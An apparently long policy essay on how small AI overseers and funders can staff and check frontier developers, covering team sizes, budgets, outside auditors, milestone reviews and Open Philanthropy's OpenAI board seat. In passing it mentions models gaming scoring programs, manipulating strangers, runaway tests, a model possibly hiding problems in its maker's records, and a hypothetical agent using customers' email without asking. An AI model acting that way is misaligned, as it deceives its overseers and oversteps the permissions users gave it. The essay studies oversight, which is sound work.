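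No plausible pay rise would close a gap that size, so overseers have to find people who will take the job for other reasons. Avoidable obstacles such as slow hiring therefore matter more. Hiring at the AI Office took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty in autumn 2025. The office also had no head of its safety unit at that time. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as its chief scientific adviser.

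The AI Office can hire only EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance its staff among the EU's 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, who researches AI policy at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small and that many of these people move to the US or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

CAISI requires applicants to be American citizens. Its advertisement for a research scientist, published by NIST, told them to apply through the government's general jobs website with a résumé of no more than two pages, and said that any further pages would not be read. Applicants also had to list the hours they worked in each previous job for that experience to count. A good researcher can tolerate this process, but it probably seems odd to one who has an offer from a company that has already read her papers.

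AISI could pay more than the civil service normally does, and it recruits people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Ian Hogarth, its chair, attributes this to a design that freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. It also started with £100 million. Researchers who join get early access to frontier models, a lot of computing power and a chance to publish. CAISSI can no longer offer researchers the chance to publish, which probably makes recruitment harder.

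AISI has an easier job than the AI Office in one respect, because it has no law to enforce. Its staff can concentrate on advanced models, while the AI Office also needs people to run formal proceedings. Yet even AISI grew only from about 90 technical staff to "over 100" over most of a year, so money and flexible rules haven't produced rapid growth lately.

The AI Office has hired some strong people for its safety unit, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. At least two AI Office staff moved to AISI in 2025. The AI Office lost their expertise, but the public lost little, because they still work for a government that tests the same companies' models.

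The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* urged the Commission to look outside the EU institutions for its scientific adviser, and noted that Britain and America had hired former DeepMind and OpenAI researchers. Such recruits know which questions developers prefer to avoid. But they may also have to judge the work of former colleagues, or of a company they hope to return to, so an overseer that relies on them needs rules about which developers they can review.

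### Questioning specialists and doing their work

A count of technical staff doesn't measure what they can do. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished interactional expertise (enough to question specialists) from contributory expertise (enough to do their work). Collins acquired the interactional kind by spending decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves. In a test published in 2006, he and one of the physicists answered the same technical questions, and nine specialists compared their answers. Seven couldn't tell which answers were the physicist's, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

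This is encouraging for an overseer that can't afford many engineers, though few overseers can wait decades. Suppose a developer reports in its safety case that its model failed a hacking task on every attempt. A reviewer with interactional expertise would ask how many attempts there were, which tools the model had and whether anyone read the transcripts. If the developer answers honestly, the reviewer could discover that the test was too weak to support the conclusion.

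Only a colleague with contributory expertise, meaning the ability to do the technical work themselves, could find out what a stronger test would have shown. The Institute for Progress points out that revealing a model's highest capabilities requires experimenting with the software around it. Evaluators also have to read through hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it failed because a question was faulty or succeeded by brute force.

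Interactional expertise goes out of date quickly in AI, and people maintain it mainly by talking to those who do the work. Most people who train frontier models work for the developers, so a reviewer who keeps her knowledge current could become close to the companies she reviews. AISI reduces this problem by doing its own research, which gives its reviewers expert colleagues to talk to.

Expertise is also narrower than a job title suggests. Virkkunen said that most of the AI Office's safety unit had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". She was answering a question prompted by Anthropic's Mythos, a model known for its hacking ability, so cybersecurity was the relevant skill. But a security engineer who can secure a test environment may know only the basics of how training shapes a model's behaviour, and nothing about virology.

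### The smallest team for each task

The team sizes below are estimates of the fewest people who could do each job competently, assuming 200 working days a year. They exclude managers and support staff.

| Task | Expertise needed | Smallest team | What the team would still miss |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Reading 30 safety policies a year | Care, with a specialist to consult | 2, part-time | A plan that reads well but wouldn't work |
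| Challenging a safety case | Interactional, in AI and in the danger concerned | 3 | Tests that got too little out of the model |
| Designing a test | Contributory, in AI and in the danger concerned | 3 | Dangers the designers didn't think of |
| Running a test securely | Contributory, in security engineering | 2 in office hours, 6 around the clock | Misbehaviour that looks like normal activity |
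| Bringing a legal case | Legal, plus a contributory expert as witness | 4 | Harmful conduct that is legal |

**Reading policies** for 30 developers takes 150 days, at the five days per developer used in the earlier allocation example. Rechecking a fifth of the files takes another 30 days. One person could do both in a year, but a second person should do the recheck because people are bad at spotting their own mistakes.

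The AI Office first used its investigatory powers on 29 August 2026, when it sent binding requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. This kind of work can cover many companies because checking whether a summary exists is simple and much the same letter can go to everyone. The office also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. Those letters are nearly as easy to write, but somebody has to judge the replies.

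**Challenging a safety case** needs three reviewers. One understands AI models and another understands the danger, such as a biologist for a case about pathogens. The third, who is not attached to either field, tests each step of the argument. If each spends four weeks on a case, a review takes 60 working days of staff time and the team can complete ten a year. Reviewing thirty cases a year would take nine people.

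**Designing a test** takes an engineer who can get a model to perform at its best, a subject specialist who can recognize a dangerous answer, and someone who tries to pass the test without doing the task. The third person is needed because models have repeatedly found ways around scoring programs that their designers thought were sound. The engineer and the specialist could also review safety cases, so the two tasks together need four people instead of six.

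The choice of hours matters most for running a test securely. A year has 8,760 hours and an employee works about 1,600 of them, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes six people. AISI's security team stopped its runaway tests within about an hour of noticing strange traffic, but this happened in the morning, when people were at work. A small overseer could avoid round-the-clock staffing by running dangerous tests only while two engineers are present, one to operate the test and one to watch it. A 60-hour test would then take seven or eight working days instead of two and a half days of continuous running, which is a tolerable delay unless the developer is about to release the model.

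**Bringing a legal case** requires at least four people. Two are lawyers, because a large developer will send many more. The others are an investigator to assemble the evidence and a technical witness. The witness may need more than interactional expertise, since the company's engineers can claim that she has never built such a system and doesn't understand the results. If the overseer has an engineer who designs tests, that engineer could be the witness.

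With this sharing, an overseer could carry out one of each task at a time with eleven people: two readers, four technical reviewers and test designers, two security engineers, two lawyers and an investigator. Each extra danger the overseer covers adds at least one subject specialist. The team would also be fragile, because a specialist such as its only biologist might leave.

CAISSI and the AI Office are both probably above this minimum, so they are large enough to do serious work, but not for many developers at once. An overseer with only six experts is below the minimum and should probably stop running tests and bringing cases before it stops challenging safety cases, because people who can challenge them can also judge work by outsiders.

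### How advocates reach figures of 100 or more

Estimates of the staff overseers need are generally several times what they have now. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models in the EU by 2030. Christoph reports this figure and Pour Demain's finding that projected staff and budgets look inadequate, but doesn't give the calculation behind the figure. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech news site, says that eight think tanks asked for the same number in an open letter. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone.

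One way to check whether 160 staff is reasonable is to estimate the workload. Apollo Research's study of one risk at OpenAI takes 24 person-months, or two people for a year. The EU rules single out four broad kinds of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and risks to fundamental rights. Studying all four at ten developers every year would take 40 such studies, or 80 experts. Lawyers, compliance staff, managers and people to answer complaints could plausibly account for the other 80.

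So 160 is about right if the EU wants deep engagement with ten developers on every major risk every year. With thirty developers, it would need 240 experts, not counting lawyers. If it studied each of the ten every second year, 40 experts would be enough, which is close to the safety unit's present size, though the unit's staff also have other work. The estimate depends mostly on how many developers the overseer studies and how often, and much less on anything specific to AI.

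The Institute for Progress published the method it used to estimate what CAISI needs. It listed the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives the centre, estimated the people and computing each would need, and asked members of leading evaluation organisations about the results. A "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year and an "equipped" one $84 million. At the $454,000 per employee worked out above, those budgets correspond to about 57 and 185 staff.

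The limited version would run basic tests on new models and draft baseline standards, but it would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. The administration has already asked Congress for about as much money as this version would need. NIST slides show a request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, while the think tank gives the requested budget as $27 million.

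The $84 million estimate is less reliable than it looks, for two reasons. The think tank compared its staffing estimates with AISI's, so the similarity between its total and AISI's budget is not independent confirmation. It also assumed that a test could run for many years before needing major changes. That seems optimistic, given that AISI had to rewrite its procedures after a single generation of models began to manipulate strangers. If tests last only a year or two, the people who build them can't move on to other work, and the centre would need more of them.

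The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed a larger body, CAISI+, with 80 to 150 technical staff and a budget of $67–155 million a year. If each technical employee cost $350,000 a year, 80 would cost $28 million and 150 would cost $52.5 million, less than half of the budget in both cases.

Much of the difference presumably comes from the other functions the memo proposed for the centre. It would hold copies of developers' model weights in a facility that could resist attack by a foreign government, and would warn the president directly in an emergency. Setting it up would cost another $155–275 million. An overseer that tests models on the developer's own machines doesn't need such a facility, though it then has to trust the developer not to watch or interfere. The memo also estimated that recruiting the technical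 staff would take more than a year, so Congress couldn't add this capacity in the middle of a crisis.

Jay Obernolte, a congressman sponsoring a bill to put the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. His agreement with the two reports is somewhat reassuring, but all three advocate a bigger centre, and none addresses what another $10 million would prevent.

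Other regulators' ratios of staff to companies are only rough benchmarks, because the companies they oversee differ greatly from frontier AI developers. During the savings and loan crisis, a supervisor eventually had at most three lenders to watch. That ratio would give ten supervisors for thirty AI developers, which is too few for companies whose products change monthly and whose risks span several sciences.

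National wealth is also a poor guide to how large an overseer should be, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. The Institute for Progress calculated that the US would spend $850 million a year on its centre if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does, but there's no reason why the American centre should be ten times the size of the British one.

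Other regulators' staffing is a better guide for the legal work. The Commission already enforces the Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, and it opened formal proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers. Christoph notes that the team had a larger staff and years of experience with competition law. A case against an AI developer would follow similar steps, so the number of lawyers on Digital Services Act cases is a sensible starting point for estimating how many the AI Office needs. That number can't be used to estimate how many people the office needs to find out whether a model is dangerous.

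### Borrowing experts, and checking them

An overseer can't hire all these people, so it has to borrow some. But if it lacks the expertise to do their work, it may not be able to tell whether they did it well.

The EU has gone furthest in using outside experts. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). Panel members have other jobs. If each gave ten days a year, the panel would supply 600 days, adding the equivalent of three full-time staff to a unit of 36. The panel's range of expertise is more valuable than the extra time. For example, two days of a virologist's help at the right moment could save the office from a serious mistake, and the safety unit has enough technical staff to question her advice.

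The AI Office also planned to spend €9.08 million on contractors to help it monitor compliance and assess models' risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. At American costs, that would buy about 30 person-years of work. The unit's own staff can supervise this much outside work if they write precise contracts and repeat some of the tests. They would find it harder to notice a danger that the contract didn't mention and the contractor overlooked.

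Sharing evaluators between countries would avoid a lot of duplication, since every government is worried about the same few models. According to Christoph, the EU, the US, Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to an international network that is developing common methods for evaluation and documentation. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, which DSIT describes as an international reference point. If a country had three good engineers, they could rerun a sample of AISI's tests and spend the rest of their time on something AISI hadn't covered.

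Relying entirely on a foreign evaluator is riskier. If every government uses the same test, they all miss the same problems. The evaluator's own government can also silence it, as happened to CAISSI, or developers can stop giving it models. A country that relies on a foreign evaluator needs enough expertise to notice when the results become less thorough.

American lawmakers have mostly turned to private auditors. Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028. If ten developers each needed an audit covering four risks in as much depth as Apollo's project, the auditors would need 80 experts, four-fifths as many as AISI's technical staff. Unless the profession grows very quickly, most audits will be much shallower than that. Illinois could check whether the audits were shallow by having a few engineers repeat a random selection of the auditors' tests, much as engineering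 colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. Without these engineers, state officials could confirm only that each developer had filed an audit.

Two California bills from 2025 would require different amounts of expertise from the state. As introduced, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with a state agency and let the public report misconduct. Clerks could run the register, which would at least make dishonest auditors easier to trace. SB 813, as introduced, would require more expertise, because the attorney general would have to approve the private organisations that certify developers. Certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over injuries.

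To approve a certifier, an overseer has to judge its whole method, which takes at least three people like those who challenge safety cases. A mistake would also be more serious under SB 813, because a developer could use a worthless certificate in court against people its system had harmed. The aviation regulator's experience with Boeing's employees is a reason to keep examining a certifier's work after approving it.

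The six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to use auditors, but nobody outside those companies clearly has the job of checking the auditors. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor whether companies keep their promises. CAISSI would be the natural choice. It has perhaps 22 people, who already have other work, so it could review the auditors' methods at six companies but couldn't repeat many of their tests.

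AI tools are the cheapest help available, and a small overseer will need them to get through the documents developers produce. They are good at finding every mention of a subject in a large file and listing the differences between two versions of a safety policy, and a reader can check these results in minutes. Judging which results matter is harder, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found when they delegated analysis to AI agents.

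When an overseer uses a tool to flag important pages, reading a sample of the unflagged pages is a poor way to check the tool if important pages are rare. Suppose a file has 10,000 pages, of which 50 matter. The tool flags 200 pages, including 30 of the important ones, and misses the other 20. An official who reads 500 of the 9,800 unflagged pages at random has about a 35 percent chance of seeing none of the 20, and could easily conclude that the tool missed nothing.

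A better check is to plant problems in a copy of the file. A technical expert writes 20 realistic entries, such as a note that someone disabled monitoring during a test, and a colleague hides them among the real ones. If the tool finds only 12, the overseer knows roughly how far to trust it with problems of that kind. Writing convincing entries requires someone with contributory expertise, but perhaps for only a week, and the same entries can test several tools. The overseer should also avoid using a developer's own model to review that developer's records, since a model that hides problems in its maker's tests might hide them here too.

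## How funders oversee the developers they pay for

A funder can take on only as many developers as its staff have time to understand, while a regulator has to deal with every developer the law covers, however few experts it employs.

### What a funder can and can't do

Funders usually don't have to justify a refusal, so they can reject a developer because its safety plan is vague or its managers dodge questions. Their funding agreements can set conditions that no law requires, such as outside testing before each release. A large investor or donor may ask for a board seat, which brings a vote and access to internal papers. A funder that pays in stages can also stop paying when it loses confidence in the developer, whereas a regulator generally needs legal grounds to halt a company's work and has to defend them on appeal.

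A funder's powers mostly come from its agreement with the developer. It can't compel the developer to answer questions that the agreement doesn't cover, and it can't impose fines. If the developer breaks a promise, the funder can withhold the next payment or go to court, which is slow and uncertain. Elon Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and later sued over its shift towards making money. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. One verdict doesn't settle what donors can enforce, but few funders could afford a lawsuit like his.

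The threat to withhold money has limits too. Suppose a funder still owes a developer £1 million, and there is a 50 percent chance that the developer couldn't replace it. Losing the payment would cost the developer £500,000 on average. On financial grounds alone, the developer would agree to safety tests costing £100,000 to keep the payment, but it wouldn't delay a release if the delay cost £5 million.

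### Milestones and programme managers

A funder using checklist oversight starts with a due-diligence questionnaire about such things as ownership, security and safety policies. The developer must then meet milestones, which are targets with agreed dates, and submit a standard report on each. A funder that engages deeply might assign a technical programme manager who knows the field, make regular site visits, or serve on the developer's board.

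Suppose the invented company Larkfield must get its browsing agent to complete 90 percent of a set of test tasks by June. It could reach this milestone by letting the agent use customers' email accounts without asking, and a standard report might not mention this. A programme manager who spent an afternoon using the agent might notice the new permissions and ask who approved them.

### Investors who could fly direct

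It is hard to tell whether a funder's attention improves a company, because good investors also pick good companies. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, by Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, gets around this problem by studying venture capitalists, who invest in young companies and often advise them closely. It looks at what happens when a new airline route lets these investors visit more often a company they chose before the route opened.

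For example, Flagship Ventures, near Boston, had invested in Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City. The fastest journey between them included a stop in Chicago until 1988, when Delta introduced a direct flight. Bernstein and colleagues compare the change in Anesta's patents after 1988 with the change at companies whose investors had not gained a faster route. They also account for anything else that affected companies in Salt Lake City, or companies with Boston investors, in the same year.

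The data covered 22,986 American companies between 1977 and 2006. New routes shortened the round trip for 1,131 pairs of companies and lead investors by an average of about two hours. Afterwards these companies produced 3.1 percent more patents, and citations per patent rose by 5.8 percent. Their chance of a stock-market listing or a substantial sale in a given year rose by about 1.4 percentage points.

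These gains took a year or two to appear. There was no sign of extra patents before the routes opened, though there might have been if airlines were following successful companies. Faster routes to a company's other investors had no detectable effect. Those investors usually leave the monitoring to the lead investor, so this is good evidence that the lead investor's attention mattered.

Nobody recorded the visits themselves, so Bernstein and colleagues surveyed venture capitalists. Of the 306 who replied, 86 percent agreed that direct flights increase the time investors spend at companies. Respondents reported spending 48 percent of their time monitoring and assisting companies, and visiting each one about ten times a year on average. Only 14.5 percent of those contacted replied, and they tended to work for larger firms, so their answers may not be typical.

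"Monitoring and assisting" covers two different jobs. A visiting investor might discover that a manager is hiding bad news, or might introduce her to a useful customer, and either could lead to more patents. Patents and sales also measure innovation and commercial success rather than safety, and an investor who visits an AI company more often could well help it release a dangerous model sooner.

Bernstein and colleagues also roughly calculated whether investors should have been this involved before the new flights existed. They concluded that the extra profit probably wouldn't have justified expensive measures such as hiring more partners. So the extra contact became worthwhile once the flights made it easier. The effect on patents was about four and a half times as large at early-stage companies, which is a reason for a small funder to spend more of its experts' time on new developers than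 on established ones.

### Quarterly reviews at ARPA-E

Public research funders usually leave scientists alone once they have awarded a grant. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds high-risk energy research in the United States, intervenes much more. Its programme directors all have research doctorates, and each can support roughly 20 projects. Every quarter they review each project's progress and rate it green, yellow or red, according to the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*. Red means the team has missed a major milestone and may not recover.

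Directors use judgment when they apply the ratings checklist. If a team misses a milestone, the director tries to find out why and may lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. If the team meets its targets too easily, the director may make later ones harder. Staff added or deleted milestones in at least 45 percent of projects. The share of projects with any milestone changes is probably higher, because the database often missed changes to dates and technical targets.

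A project rated red had a 34 percent chance of a better rating in the next quarter. Some projects recovered after several red quarters in a row and ran to the end, so automatically stopping projects after two red ratings would have ended some of these too early. The agency stopped 25 of 440 projects before their planned end, or about 6 percent. Elsewhere, the same chapter gives a total of only 234 completed projects, which would make the share 11 percent. Either way, staff changed projects much more often than they stopped them.

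*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used ARPA-E's internal data to study the changes that agency staff made to funded projects. Staff altered timelines especially often, and they reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term research results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This suggests that staff could recognize failing projects, although the cuts may also have disrupted the work.

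ARPA-E had no comparable group of projects that its staff left alone, so these figures can't show how much active management improved the research. They also measure project success, not safety. They are still useful to a funder planning its monitoring, because they show that a simple rating system can be used alongside extensive expert judgement.

ARPA-E's programme directors normally serve for three years, and 70 percent of projects changed director at least once. The National Academies found no evidence that these changes harmed the projects. A funder worried about capture could therefore rotate its experts without necessarily losing much, though ARPA-E also employs technical contractors who help with handovers.

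ARPA-E borrowed much of this approach from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues describe an "ARPA model" in which programme directors design programmes, select projects and actively manage them. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) follows this model and funds some technical AI safety work. AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

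Both British programmes mainly fund research, not the building of frontier models, so they have to check whether the research is good, which is easier than judging whether a company is safe. If a grant-holder claims a method can detect deception in a model, an AISI researcher can try it on another model. If the method fails, the public has lost some money but is usually in no more danger than before. Good results from either programme would therefore be weak evidence of what a funder could achieve inside a company like OpenAI.

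### A seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, tried to influence a frontier developer from inside. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money.

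Open Philanthropy relied much more on close involvement with OpenAI than on a checklist. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for more research on alignment, for analysis of future policy problems and for high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy planned informal yearly reviews and a more thorough one after three years. One of its questions was whether the partnership had made concrete differences to OpenAI's activities. Its public account of the grant doesn't mention any milestones, required safety tests or payments that depended on them.

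The seat gave Karnofsky a vote and a chance to raise problems before OpenAI made decisions, but the other directors could outvote him. About two years after its founding, OpenAI listed its board as Karnofsky and three of its founders, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman. Open Philanthropy also noted that OpenAI had other significant sources of money, which weakened any threat to stop funding it. The grant was for general support, so it helped pay for OpenAI's main work of advancing AI, which may have increased the risks that Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce.

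Open Philanthropy was also very close to some of the people it would be overseeing. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties could have helped Karnofsky learn what was happening at OpenAI, because people may tell a friend things they would leave out of a report. The ties could also have made it painful for him to vote against OpenAI's plans or end the funding. Open Philanthropy made readers aware of this conflict by disclosing it, but an independent second reviewer would have done more to correct for it.

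Outsiders can't easily judge whether Karnofsky's time on the board, which ended in 2021, made OpenAI safer. Directors can rarely publish what they argued for in meetings, and nobody knows what the board would have done without him.

Later testimony shows that even a whole board can be badly informed. Helen Toner, a former director, testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Tasha McCauley, another former director, told the court that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman, the chief executive, was telling it, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Both women were on the board that fired Altman in November 2023, so they had their own decision to defend. Altman was asked at the same trial whether he was completely trustworthy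 and answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Firing a chief executive is about the strongest action a board can take, but when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. A funder that negotiates a board seat should probably also ask for written conditions, such as a requirement that managers notify the board before every release and give it the test results. Managers might still break the rule, but a director could notice that without technical expertise.

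No one appears to have published an evaluation of whether safety conditions on AI funding change what developers do. A funder that makes many small grants could run one by requiring outside safety testing for a random half of them. There are too few frontier companies for such an experiment, and they could refuse the money.

### Dividing time between choosing and monitoring

A small funder has to decide how much of its experts' time to use before it pays and how much after. Suppose it has two experts, who together work 400 days a year, and receives 40 applications for ten grants. Ten of the applicants would go on to have a serious safety problem, so choosing grantees by lottery would fund 2.5 of them on average.

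If the experts spend ten days on each application, they use all 400 days. Say this reduces the number of problem grants to 1. If they spend only two days on each, they reduce it to 1.5 and have 320 days left, or 32 for monitoring each developer they fund. Say this monitoring finds 60 percent of the problems, and the developers fix a share f of those. The number of unfixed problems is then

1.5 × (1 − 0.6f)

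If developers fix everything the funder finds, 0.6 problems remain, so the lighter selection with monitoring is better. If they fix only a quarter, about 1.3 remain, and the experts should have spent all their time on selection. The two plans leave the same number of problems when developers fix about 56 percent of what the funder finds. So monitoring is most worthwhile when the developer needs the next payment, as a start-up or a university team often does.

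Experienced funders spend a lot of time on projects after paying for them. Besides the 48 percent that venture capitalists reported, ARPA-E's directors spend at least half of their three-year terms managing projects. Half is a sensible starting point when grantees depend on the funder, though neither figure proves that it is best. As in the earlier allocation example, the experts could look briefly at every application and study only the strongest closely.

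Longer study of applications may also help less than the example assumes. At ARPA-E, 49 percent of the selected projects would not have been funded if staff had chosen those with the highest reviewers' scores. There was no evidence that these projects did worse, although the sample was small. In separate work, Goldstein and Kearney found that programme directors favoured proposals on which experts disagreed, without a significant loss in short-term performance.

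Scores do have some predictive value, however. The National Academies cite a study of American medical research grants in which projects with worse scores later produced fewer publications and patents. They also cite evidence that when managers overruled a hiring test, the people they hired left sooner. A small funder could reasonably use scores to discard the weakest applications and have its experts review the rest.

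An AI funder should consider what reviewers disagree about before copying ARPA-E's preference for projects that divide them. ARPA-E can fund a battery that half its reviewers expect to fail, because a failed project wastes little more than the award, which averages $2.3 million. If half the reviewers of an AI project think it is dangerous, and they are right, the public would bear most of the harm.

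OpenAI was reportedly worth $852 billion at the time of the 2026 verdict, more than 28,000 times Open Philanthropy's grant. A small funder that turned down such a company would keep its own money out of a risky project, but the project would still go ahead. The funder's experts would probably achieve more by overseeing start-ups that need the money, or by choosing independent evaluators to fund.
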